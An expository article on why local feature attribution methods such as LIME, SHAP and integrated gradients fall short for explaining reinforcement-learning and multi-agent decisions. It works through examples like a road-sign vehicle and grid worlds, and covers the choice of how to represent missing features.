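# Limits of Local Feature Attribution for Explaining Sequential and Multi-Agent Decisions

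## What a local attribution computes and what a sequence of decisions adds

Local feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and saliency maps. They were designed for models that take one input and return one prediction, such as a classifier that labels a photograph. Engineers now also apply them to agents, which choose one action after another in an environment that changes as they act.

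*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes an autonomous vehicle that crosses a city by reading road signs, each showing the direction of the destination and the distance to it. At one junction the vehicle turns right, and a passenger asks why. A local attribution for this turn consists of two numbers, one for the direction on the sign and one for the distance. These numbers are useful if the passenger wants to know which part of the sign mattered, but little help if the passenger wants to know where the vehicle was trying to go, whether a wrong turn two junctions back explains the detour, or whether the vehicle was making room for an oncoming car.

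### LIME: fit a simple model nearby

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME only needs to query the model f, without access to its internals. For an input x, it works in four steps.

1. Describe x by on/off switches that a person can read. For a text, each switch stands for the presence of one word; for an image, for one patch of similar pixels.
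2. Make many perturbed copies of x by turning random switches off (deleting the word, greying out the patch), and record the model's output for each copy z.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model g to the recorded outputs by minimising the weighted squared error Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², usually with a cap on the number of features. The coefficients of g are the scores.

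If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, the explanation might give positive scores to "sneeze" and "headache" and a negative score to "no fatigue". The explanation is limited by the features it turns on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels every sepia-toned photo as retro, no pattern of present and absent image patches will reveal that rule.

### Shapley values and SHAP: average over all orders

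Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. Beechey and colleagues illustrate them with a parliament of 100 members, in which parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2. Passing a vote takes a simple majority, which any two parties have together but none has alone. If the parties join a coalition one at a time in random order, the second to join always turns a losing side into a winning one. Each party comes second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and party C has as much voting power as A.

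To explain a prediction, let the features be the players. The characteristic function v(C) is what the model would output if only the features in the set C were known. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so something has to stand in for the absent features, and the choice of stand-in affects the scores. With n features in the full set F, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

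where the sum runs over every set C that does not contain i. The right-hand bracket is what i adds when it joins C. The factor on the left is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. The formula is thus the average in the parliament example, written out for any number of players.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
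- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same score.
- Nullity: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.

Nullity may look like a formality, but an equal split among all the players would satisfy the other three axioms.

SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values for a model's features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same additive form, g = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. They proved that only Shapley values give an explanation of this form that matches the model's output at the input being explained, assigns zero to missing features, and never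 lowers a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

LIME's weights do not guarantee this, because they were chosen by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that do. A copy with k of its M features present gets the weight (M − 1) / [(M choose k) · k · (M − k)], and the same linear regression then returns Shapley values. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are present, which forces the linear model to agree exactly with the real one in both cases. An exact calculation needs v for all 2ᴹ coalitions, which is rarely feasible above about 20 features, so most versions of SHAP sample coalitions instead.

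### Gradient methods: follow the slope

If the model is differentiable, as a neural network is, an option that needs less computation is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes slightly. Plotting the gradients over an image gives one common kind of saliency map, a heat map of the regions where a small change would affect the output most.

The gradient describes the slope at the input and nowhere else. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the only feature in the model gets no credit for an output that depends on it entirely. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and adds up the slopes along the straight line from x′ to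 x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it corresponds to efficiency for Shapley values. They report that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough in practice.

### The same prediction under every method

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a two-feature model to show that methods can disagree even when none of them is wrong. The model is f = x₁·x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so a missing feature takes the value 0. The output is 1, and it falls to 0 if either feature is missing.

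The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can join. If x₁ joins first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ raises it to 1, so x₂ gets the credit. In the other order x₁ gets the credit, so each feature averages 1/2. Integrated gradients uses the line from the baseline to the input, which consists of the points (α, α). The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this line, and integrating α from 0 to 1 again gives 1/2.

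The plain gradient uses only the slope at (1, 1), which is 1 for both features. Leave-one-out, which scores a feature by how much the output changes when that feature alone is removed, also gives each feature 1 − 0 = 1.

LIME's scores fall in between. Suppose the linear model has an intercept and no cap on features, and is fitted to four copies of the input, one for each on/off combination. If D is the Euclidean distance, each feature switched off multiplies a copy's weight by q = exp(−1/σ²), and each feature's fitted coefficient is 1/(1 + q). A wide kernel brings the scores close to 1/2, and a narrow one brings them close to 1.

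| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (SHAP) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| LIME, with q = 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when one feature alone is removed. If the output is a product of features, removing any one of them reduces the output to zero, so the scores can add up to 2 when the output is 1. Reading them as percentages of the decision counts the same credit twice.

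Shapley values divide the credit between features but do not show whether each feature needs the other to have an effect. At (1, 1), both features have a Shapley value of 1/2 under the product x₁x₂, under max(x₁, x₂), where either feature is enough, and under the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, where each contributes half independently. Leave-one-out scores distinguish the three functions, since each feature scores 1 under the product, 0 under the maximum and 1/2 under the average. Someone judging an explanation would therefore benefit from seeing both sets of scores.

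Shapley values and integrated gradients can also differ. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), again with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give the whole output to x₁, which determines the minimum along the entire line from baseline to input, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Attributions also depend on the baseline. With (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), integrated gradients for the product become 0 and 1.

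### What the scores are good for

A single prediction is an easy case for local attribution methods, because the input contains everything the model used, there is one output to explain, and anyone with access to the model can query it again on altered copies of the input. The most convincing use of these methods is finding out that a model gets right answers for bad reasons.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the image patches that LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, and the flaw was deliberate and easy to recognise once highlighted,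 so the result does not show how people would fare with subtler flaws.

Their experiment with text is closer to ordinary practice. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of the held-out posts. LIME showed that its predictions depended on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new set of web pages, the classifier was right on only 57.3%, against 69.0% for a version trained on cleaned data, although the cleaned version had scored lower on the original test. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning could usually pick the better classifier from the explanations, and could improve the worse one by marking words for deletion. In a separate check on simple models that used at most ten features per prediction, LIME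 recovered more than 90% of the features the models used.

There is also a legal reason to want explanations of single predictions, since often one prediction harms one person, as Galinkin (2022) notes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*. But Galinkin cites studies in which people believed an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random, and concludes that adopting these methods may be worse than doing without them. The wolf and newsgroup results do not refute this, since in both cases people could check the highlighted features against what they already knew about wolves and religion. People who lack such knowledge can believe a list of scores much more easily than they can test it.

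### The vocabulary of decisions in sequence

The standard terms for an agent that acts repeatedly come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For the vehicle, the state's features might be the current junction and the direction and distance on the sign. An *action* is a choice available in that state, such as turning left. The *policy*, written π(s, a), maps what the agent observes to the probability of each action. After every action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number.

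The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards from a given moment on,

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the vehicle loses 1 point on each of its next two moves and gains 10 when it arrives on the third. With γ = 0.9 the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. Since the future is usually uncertain, agents work with expectations. A *value function* is the expected return under a given policy, either from a state, v(s), or from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards, q(s, a).

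A *trajectory* is the ordered record of what an agent observed and did in one run. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write it as (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), with an internal state, an action and an observation at every step, and contrast it with the single mapping y = f(x) that attribution methods assume. They study agents built on large language models, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as search engines or booking systems. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) lists user messages, the agent's responses, tool interactions, retrieved material, memory and system instructions among the components of such an agent's trajectory.

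Some researchers also use "attribution" to mean finding the trajectories in an agent's training data that shaped its policy. *TREX* (2026), for example, describes training smaller policies with particular trajectories left out and comparing how they behave. That work explains where a policy came from, but a passenger who asks about a particular turn wants to know about the current run.

The standard model for several agents is the stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in 1953, according to *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020). Every agent picks an action, the joint action determines the next state, and each agent receives its own reward; *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) gives a typical version. Often no agent can observe the full state. Each agent's policy then depends on its own history of observations and actions, as *Reinforcement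 Learning* (2024) defines it, and that history may or may not include what the others did. Whether a policy is good also depends on the other agents' policies. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) defines a *best response* as a policy that maximises an agent's expected return given the policies of all the others. When two cars meet at a narrow bridge, a driver's best response is to go if the other waits and to wait if the other goes.

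### What a score for one step leaves out

An engineer can compute a local attribution for one step of a trajectory. The output to be explained is commonly the probability π(s, a) of the chosen action, though it could also be the return or a forecast of it. Beechey and colleagues do this for a vehicle that follows the arrow on a sign when the sign is readable and otherwise turns left or right at random. The probability of turning right is 1/2 when the sign is hidden and 1 when it is visible, so the Shapley value of the direction is 0.5 and that of the distance is 0.

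Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain one action, one sequence of interactions or the whole policy. These two scores explain one action. Chaduvula and colleagues consider such scores informative for an agent only when they come with the actions the agent could have taken, the state variables behind its choice, and a way to join the steps into an account of the whole run.

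The vehicle's scores of 0.5 and 0 leave out three things. The first is how the agent's earlier actions helped produce the state. If the vehicle faces this sign only because it missed a turn, no division of credit between direction and distance will reflect that. The second is the outcome the agent was aiming for. In Beechey and colleagues' city, left and right lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign determined the turn without affecting the distance travelled, and a score of 0.5 fits a vehicle that is planning a route as well as one that merely obeys arrows. The third is how other agents would respond, because the scores treat them as part of the environment. If the vehicle turned right because another driver would have cut in on a left turn, the sign does not contain that reason.

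## Deciding whether to explain the action, its outcome or a prediction

The score of 0.5 for the direction on the sign measures its contribution to the probability that the vehicle turns right. Applying the same Shapley calculation to the return the vehicle collects after the turn, or to a forecast of that return, would give different scores for the same sign. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, showed that published explanations of agents had confused these quantities. They proposed the framework SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), which Beechey and colleagues extended in 2025 to cover behaviour, outcome and prediction.

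Whether to explain the action, its outcome or a prediction depends on the question. A passenger who wants to know why the vehicle turned right needs an explanation of the action. A city that wants to know which signs must stay readable for vehicles to arrive on time needs an explanation of the outcome. A passenger who wants to know why the dashboard shows a late arrival needs an explanation of the prediction.

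### Three games with the same players

All three games use the features of the state s as players and apply the same Shapley formula, so they differ only in their characteristic function.

To fill in for missing features, Beechey and colleagues draw on the agent's own experience. Let w(s′ | C) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s′ under its policy π, counting only states that match s on the set C of known features. The three characteristic functions are then:

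- Behaviour: B(C) = Σ w(s′ | C) π(s′, a), the average probability of action a over the matching states.
- Outcome: O(C) = the expected return from s if the agent chooses its action in s with the probabilities B(C) and follows its normal policy π in every other state.
- Prediction: P(C) = Σ w(s′ | C) v̂(s′), the average over the matching states of an estimate v̂ of the return. The estimate can come from the agent's own value function or from an outside observer.

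Beechey and colleagues prove that the average B(C) has the smallest mean squared error relative to the original policy among all policies that use only the features in C. When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, any single action has probability zero, so they explain the policy's average action instead.

The outcome and prediction games are easy to confuse because both are in units of return. In the outcome game, a missing feature changes what the agent does in s, which changes the return. In the prediction game, the agent acts as before, and only the forecast is made without the feature.

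### The road-sign vehicle in all three games

On its way through the city, the vehicle comes to two junctions, each with a sign. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. The vehicle turns right, then left, and arrives. The reward is −1 for each move, plus 10 for arriving, with no discounting, so the return is 8 from the 10-mile junction and 9 from the 2-mile junction. Left and right are equally good at the 10-mile junction, but at the 2-mile junction turning right takes the vehicle off the map and ends the trip with a return of −1.

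Beechey and colleagues compare two vehicles that drive identically when they can read the whole sign. The direction-only vehicle, from the earlier example, turns at random when it can't see the arrow. The two-clue vehicle can pick its turn from either the arrow or the distance, and turns at random only when it can see neither. The table gives the value of each characteristic function for every set of known features, and the resulting scores.

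| Quantity explained | Junction | Vehicle | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Score of direction | Score of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right | 10 miles | Direction-only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability of turning right | 10 miles | Two-clue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return | 10 miles | Either | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
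| Return | 2 miles | Direction-only | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Return | 2 miles | Two-clue | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Predicted return | 10 miles | Either | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Predicted return | 2 miles | Either | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the 10-mile junction the return is 8 whichever way the vehicle turns, so hiding the sign doesn't change the return and both features score 0. At the 2-mile junction a vehicle that turns at random gets 9 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 4. For the direction-only vehicle, seeing the arrow raises this to 9 whether or not it already knows the distance, so the direction gets all 5 points. For the two-clue vehicle, whichever clue is revealed first raises the average from 4 to 9, and the other adds nothing. Each clue comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 2.5 points.

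The predictions do not depend on how either vehicle would drive without the sign. The vehicle visits both junctions equally often, so the forecast with no information is 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Either clue alone identifies the junction, which lowers the forecast by 0.5 at the 10-mile junction and raises it by 0.5 at the 2-mile junction. Each clue gets half of the change.

For the direction-only vehicle at the 10-mile junction, the arrow scores 0.5, 0 or −0.25 depending on the target, and all three scores are correct. The −0.25 means that the arrow lowers the forecast, because right-pointing arrows occur only far from the destination. A passenger who saw only that score might wrongly think the arrow had discouraged the right turn.

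The direction-only vehicle's behaviour scores depend on how we assume it drives when the arrow is missing. If B(C) is computed by averaging over the states the vehicle visits, the direction-only vehicle gets the same scores as the two-clue vehicle, even though its policy never uses the distance. This happens because the distance predicts the turn as reliably as the arrow does on this route.

A clue can also help the agent while lowering its predicted return. Beechey and colleagues use a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the hidden code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent loses a point for every wrong guess. The agent first guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is right. This clue gets a positive score for the agent's next guess and for its return because it leaves only two possible codes. It gets a negative score for the predicted return because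 a clue of zero would have left only one code, BB, and the prediction would have been higher.

### Why SHAP on a value function does not explain results

Several earlier studies, including work on emergency control of power grids and on traffic signals, applied the SHAP software package to an agent's value function. The resulting plots explain the value function's predictions, as two counterexamples in the 2023 paper show. They can be mistaken for explanations of what makes the agent succeed because the predicted quantity is an expected return.

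In one example, an agent starts in the bottom row of a grid with two columns and three rows and has to reach the top. It loses 1 point per move and gains 10 at the goal. North is the best move in every square, so the agent would do just as well without seeing its coordinates, and both coordinates should score 0. But when Beechey and colleagues applied Shapley values to the value of moving north from a bottom square, the vertical coordinate scored −0.5. Moving north is worth 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row, or 8.5 on average, so learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8.

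The other example shows the opposite error. An agent plays Tic-Tac-Toe as X against an opponent that never makes a mistake, so the best it can do is draw, and the value function is 0 in every position. In one position the opponent has two noughts in a line and the agent must block. Shapley values for the value function give every square a score of 0 because the prediction never varies. The outcome game gives its highest scores to the two noughts, which the agent must see to block.

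A value function predicts the return of an agent that sees everything, and hiding a feature from the prediction does not change what the agent does. The two examples are extreme, since one has the same best move in every state and the other has the same value in every state. But Beechey and colleagues also compared the two kinds of score on a randomly generated grid, and the scores differed in all 80 states.

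Beechey and colleagues suggest that prediction scores could guide an agent's choices. In a dice game from the 2025 paper, the agent may re-roll either or both of two dice. The game ends with probability 1/2 after each turn, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the dice add up to 10 or more when it ends. When the dice show a 3 and a 6, the predicted return is 0.67, and the scores are −0.22 for the 3 and 0.23 for the 6. In every state of this game, a die has a negative score exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. The dice are an unusually favourable case, though, because the agent can change each feature directly.

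### What the outcome game leaves out

The outcome game hides features only in state s, and the agent has full information in every other state. It therefore isolates what the features contribute in s but excludes what they contribute elsewhere. At the 10-mile junction the direction scores 0, although the direction-only vehicle would do badly in a city without arrows. If the arrows were missing at every junction, and the left-hand route also had a second junction where a wrong turn leaves the map, the vehicle would lose 1 point on its first move from the 10-mile junction and collect 4 on average afterwards. Its return would be 3 instead of 8, and the whole 5-point difference would be attributed to the direction.

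A city deciding whether to maintain its signs needs this second kind of calculation, which the 2023 paper calls a global explanation. The calculation hides the features in every state and averages the resulting scores over the states the agent visits. In a small grid world, the global scores were 1.43 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.64 for the vertical one.

If the agent returns to s, the features are missing there again, which can inflate the scores. The 2025 paper has a grid in which the best route from one corner is a step east and then three steps north, for a return of 6. An agent that cannot see its coordinates in that corner follows its average behavior, which is to go north six times out of seven. North is blocked there, so the agent bumps into the edge six times on average before it goes east, losing a point each time, and the return falls to 0. The return is 4 with only the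 vertical coordinate and 6 with only the horizontal one, which gives scores of 2 for the vertical coordinate and 4 for the horizontal. An agent with even a short memory would try something else after the second bump, so these scores partly reflect the assumption that the agent keeps guessing in the same way.

Features that affect the return but not the decision also score 0. Ice on the road might double the cost of a trip, but it gets no credit if the vehicle would take the same turns on a dry road. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) notes that under SVERL, a feature can be deeply embedded in how the environment works and still get no credit if the agent does not need it to choose well. The outcome game measures what the agent gains from seeing a feature, but people who ask why a run went badly often want to know more than that. The game also does not measure the value of an observation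 that the agent stores now and uses several steps later.

Outcome scores also take the most computation. Each one requires the expected return of a modified policy, and exact scores for a whole environment require this return for every combination of a state and a set of features. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate these quantities, which makes larger problems feasible but introduces some error.

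Even a correct outcome score does not show why a feature has that score. In a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, two unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome scores. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They checked this with the behaviour game, where seeing these squares unopened did make the agent more likely to choose them. Such checks are useful because it can be easy to write a plausible explanation for wrong scores. Their 2023 paper explained why a taxi's vertical position contributed much more to its return than its horizontal position, but their 2025 paper reports that they had accidentally swapped the two scores.

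### Why this action and not that one

People who ask about a decision usually have an alternative in mind. The passenger wants to know why the vehicle turned right rather than left, but a score for the probability of turning right does not compare the two.

One remedy is to explain the difference between two action probabilities, π(s, a) − π(s, b), which Rachum and colleagues propose for answering contrastive questions. Shapley values are linear, so we can find each feature's score for the difference by subtracting its score for action b from its score for action a. For the direction-only vehicle at the 10-mile junction, the direction scores 0.5 for turning right and −0.5 for turning left, so it scores 1 for the difference, and the distance scores 0.

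The alternative actions matter because a feature can make both the best and the worst action more likely. In one grid world from the 2023 paper, the horizontal coordinate contributed more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move, north. But it also made the worst move, east, more likely. The two coordinates contributed equally to the return.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, compare the actions by their value instead. They argue that SVERL's outcome scores cannot answer why an agent prefers one action to another, and propose counterfactual Shapley values, with the characteristic function

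v(C) = q_C(s, a*) − q_C(s, a),

where a* is the best action, a is the alternative, and q_C is the action value that an agent learns when it trains with only the features in C. A second version replaces the single alternative with the average over all actions other than a*. Where the next state is easy to work out, they use the value of that state in place of the action value.

Their simplest test is a 3 × 3 grid in which the best move is always to the right. Each square in the left-hand column has a value of 9, which plain Shapley values divide between row and column as 3.2 and 5.8 in the top square, 4.3 and 4.8 in the middle one, and 5.5 and 3.5 in the bottom one. In the bottom square the row appears to matter more, although moving right changes only the column. Comparing the best move with the next best gives the row 0 and the column 2 in the top and middle squares, and −1.2 and 3.2 in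 the bottom square. When Shi and colleagues averaged over all the alternatives, the column scored between 2.1 and 3.7 in each of the nine squares and the row between −0.8 and 0.4. They conclude that the column contributes more to the best decision.

This matches the intuition that a sideways move is about the column, but it does not show that the agent used the column to decide. Since moving right is best in every square, an agent that saw neither coordinate would also move right, and the outcome game would give both coordinates 0, as it does in the grid where north is always best. The column scores well here because Shi and colleagues set the value to 0 when no features are known. That choice divides the entire gap between the two actions among the features, including the part that would exist if the agent saw nothing.

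The other tests are worked examples in small standard environments. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, the best move from one square is south. Its advantage over the next-best move comes mainly from the second coordinate, which contributes 0.93, compared with 0.12 from the first.

The taxi results are less convincing. Because v is set to 0 when no features are included, the scores should add up to the value gap between the best action and the alternative, and that gap cannot be negative. In a state where the passenger has arrived and the best action is to drop them off, the scores against the lowest-ranked of the four driving moves are −3.9, −1.9, −0.3 and 0.2, which add up to −5.9. Either the learned values are inaccurate or the baseline is not 0, and in both cases the scores are not shares of the gap.

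Another problem is that the agents trained on fewer features are new agents. Beechey and colleagues rejected this approach for SVERL because a newly trained policy may not act as the original agent would without those features, especially if the original was not optimal. Shi and colleagues limit their method to fully trained policies, which reduces the problem but excludes many agents that people might want explained. They also judged the scores against their own expectations and did not test whether the scores helped anyone else understand the agent.

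Comparing actions by probability and comparing them by value can give different answers, and a reader may need both. At the 10-mile junction, the arrow accounts for the whole preference for right over left when the turns are compared by probability. There is no preference in value, because both turns are worth 8. The passenger should hear that the vehicle turned right because the arrow pointed that way, and that a left turn would have been just as good.

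An older approach splits the value gap between two actions over predicted future events instead of present inputs. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) has the agent predict features of what will follow each action, then weights the differences between the two actions' predictions so that they add up exactly to the value gap. How much this explains depends on whether people can understand the predicted features.

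Some questions are about a pattern across many decisions. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. Each time, the choice of song may be reasonable, and only the pattern needs explaining. They suggest defining a number that measures the pattern and using it in place of the return in a Shapley calculation. For a vehicle that drives too close to others, the number could be the average probability of not slowing down, over situations where another vehicle is just ahead. They have not implemented this, and they acknowledge that choosing the situations to average over can be very difficult.

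### How to tell what a published SHAP plot explains

Beechey and colleagues found that earlier papers often didn't make clear what they were explaining, so a reader may have to work it out. The most reliable clue is the function passed to the explainer.

| Function explained | Target | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one action | Action | This probability minus its average |
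| Continuous action, such as a steering angle | Action | This action minus the average action |
| Number that labels a discrete action | None | A difference between labels, which has no meaning |
| Value function, v or q | Prediction | The estimate minus the average estimate |
| Return of the agent when run with features hidden | Outcome | The return with all features minus the return with none |

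Work on docking ships and planning drone routes belongs in the row for continuous actions. Numeric labels for discrete actions are a problem because SHAP averages the model's outputs. If 0 stands for braking, 1 for holding speed and 2 for accelerating, the average of braking and accelerating is holding speed, which the agent might never do.

The units of the scores help to identify what they explain. Scores that add up to a number between −1 and 1 probably explain an action probability, and scores in points of reward explain either a prediction or an outcome. The methods section can help to distinguish those two, because explaining an outcome requires runs in which the agent acted without some of its inputs. If the researchers only passed a trained network to the SHAP package, the plot does not explain the outcome, even if it is captioned that way.

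A plot of feature attributions for the chosen action's q-value shows why the agent expects a high return from that action. On its own, it cannot show why the agent preferred that action to the others, even though many agents choose the action with the highest q-value. Suppose that being close to the destination adds 3 points to the q-value of every available action. The plot will show distance as important, but distance had no effect on which action had the highest q-value. Subtracting the attribution scores for the second-highest action removes this shared part.

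The same ambiguity affects methods other than SHAP. According to *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), attribution methods for deep reinforcement learning commonly perturb a feature and measure the change in either the values or the distribution over actions. A score that measures only the size of the change in the whole distribution has no sign and is not specific to any action, so a feature with a high score could have made the chosen action less likely.

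Under SVERL's definitions, a feature's signed scores for an action probability or a predicted return average exactly zero over the states the agent visits, because the baseline is the average over those states. A summary bar chart that ranks features across many states must therefore use absolute values, a different selection of states or a different baseline, and its creator should say which. Outcome scores can have a non-zero average, but Beechey and colleagues consider it unclear what that average means.

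## Choosing how to represent a missing feature

The rule for filling in a missing feature can change the scores even when the vehicle and the turn stay the same, as in the example of the direction-only vehicle. Every method that scores features by removing them needs such a rule. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) analyses 26 explanation methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove features, which output to study, and how to summarise the changes.

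### Four rules and what speaks for each

A fixed baseline replaces every missing feature with a set value, such as 0 or a black pixel. It needs only one model query per subset of features, but it can be hard to find a value that means "unknown". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear model with gender as an input. Against a baseline of zeros, being male scores 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if it is coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. An average baseline solves this problem but describes a person who is half male and half female.

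Marginal removal draws the missing values from a randomly chosen example in the reference data and averages the model's output over many draws: v(C) = E[f(x_C, X_rest)]. It is easy to estimate, and a feature that the model never uses always scores 0. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of popular tools such as TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models, use it by default. But the draw ignores the known features, so it can combine values that do not belong together, such as the marital status "never married" and the relationship "husband" in census data (*Asymmetric Shapley values*, 2019).

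Conditional removal defines v(C) = E[f(X) | X_C = x_C], the average of f(X) over only the examples that match the known features. SVERL's behaviour and prediction games use this rule. The matching examples are realistic, but there may be very few of them. Chen and colleagues note that hardly anyone is exactly 5.879 feet tall, so the average might include only one person. Accepting similar heights helps, but not when many features have to match at once. Researchers therefore often fit another model to estimate the average, and they can rarely measure its error because they don't know the true average.

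Retraining fits a separate model for each subset of features, so no model receives an artificial input. If all these models were optimal, the result would equal that of conditional removal. In practice they are imperfect and unrelated to the original model, so Chen and colleagues find it unsatisfying to call the result an explanation of that model. Beechey and colleagues point out that an agent's policy trained without some features may never converge, because it cannot tell different situations apart. They also reject feeding the existing policy a special "missing" value, since an agent that never saw this value in training has not learned to treat it as missing.

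### A model that ignores one of two identical features

The model f(X₁, X₂) = X₁ illustrates the difference between the rules. Suppose X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, X₂ always equals X₁, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

| Rule | Neither known | X₁ only | X₂ only | Both known | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
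| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Retraining, with perfect models | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under marginal removal, X₁ gets all the credit, because the rule still draws X₁ at random when X₂ is known. Under conditional removal, knowing that X₂ is 1 reveals that X₁ is also 1. Whichever feature joins first raises the output from 0.5 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so they split the credit equally, even though the model never uses X₂. This does not violate the nullity axiom, which applies to the characteristic function, not the model's formula.

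*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends marginal removal for explanations that are "true to the model" and conditional removal for those that are "true to the data". Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not use body mass index as an input. Conditional scores still gave it high importance, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. An engineer looking for a bug could waste days on this score. But an auditor who suspects that a lender's model tracks a protected attribute through other features needs such a score, since marginal removal would give that attribute 0. As *Null importance* (2026) stresses, the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the characteristic function.

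*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) offers a compromise. It intervenes on features as marginal removal does, but only within the region where realistic data lie. In a simulation with a model that used one of two features, the unused feature's score was much less sensitive to the correlation between them than under conditional removal. At a correlation of 0.99, the region was so thin that the method behaved similarly to conditional removal, so it does not help much with near-copies.

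Users' preferences do not show which representation is best either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws each missing feature independently of the others, which makes impossible inputs even more common.

### Why agents make the choice harder

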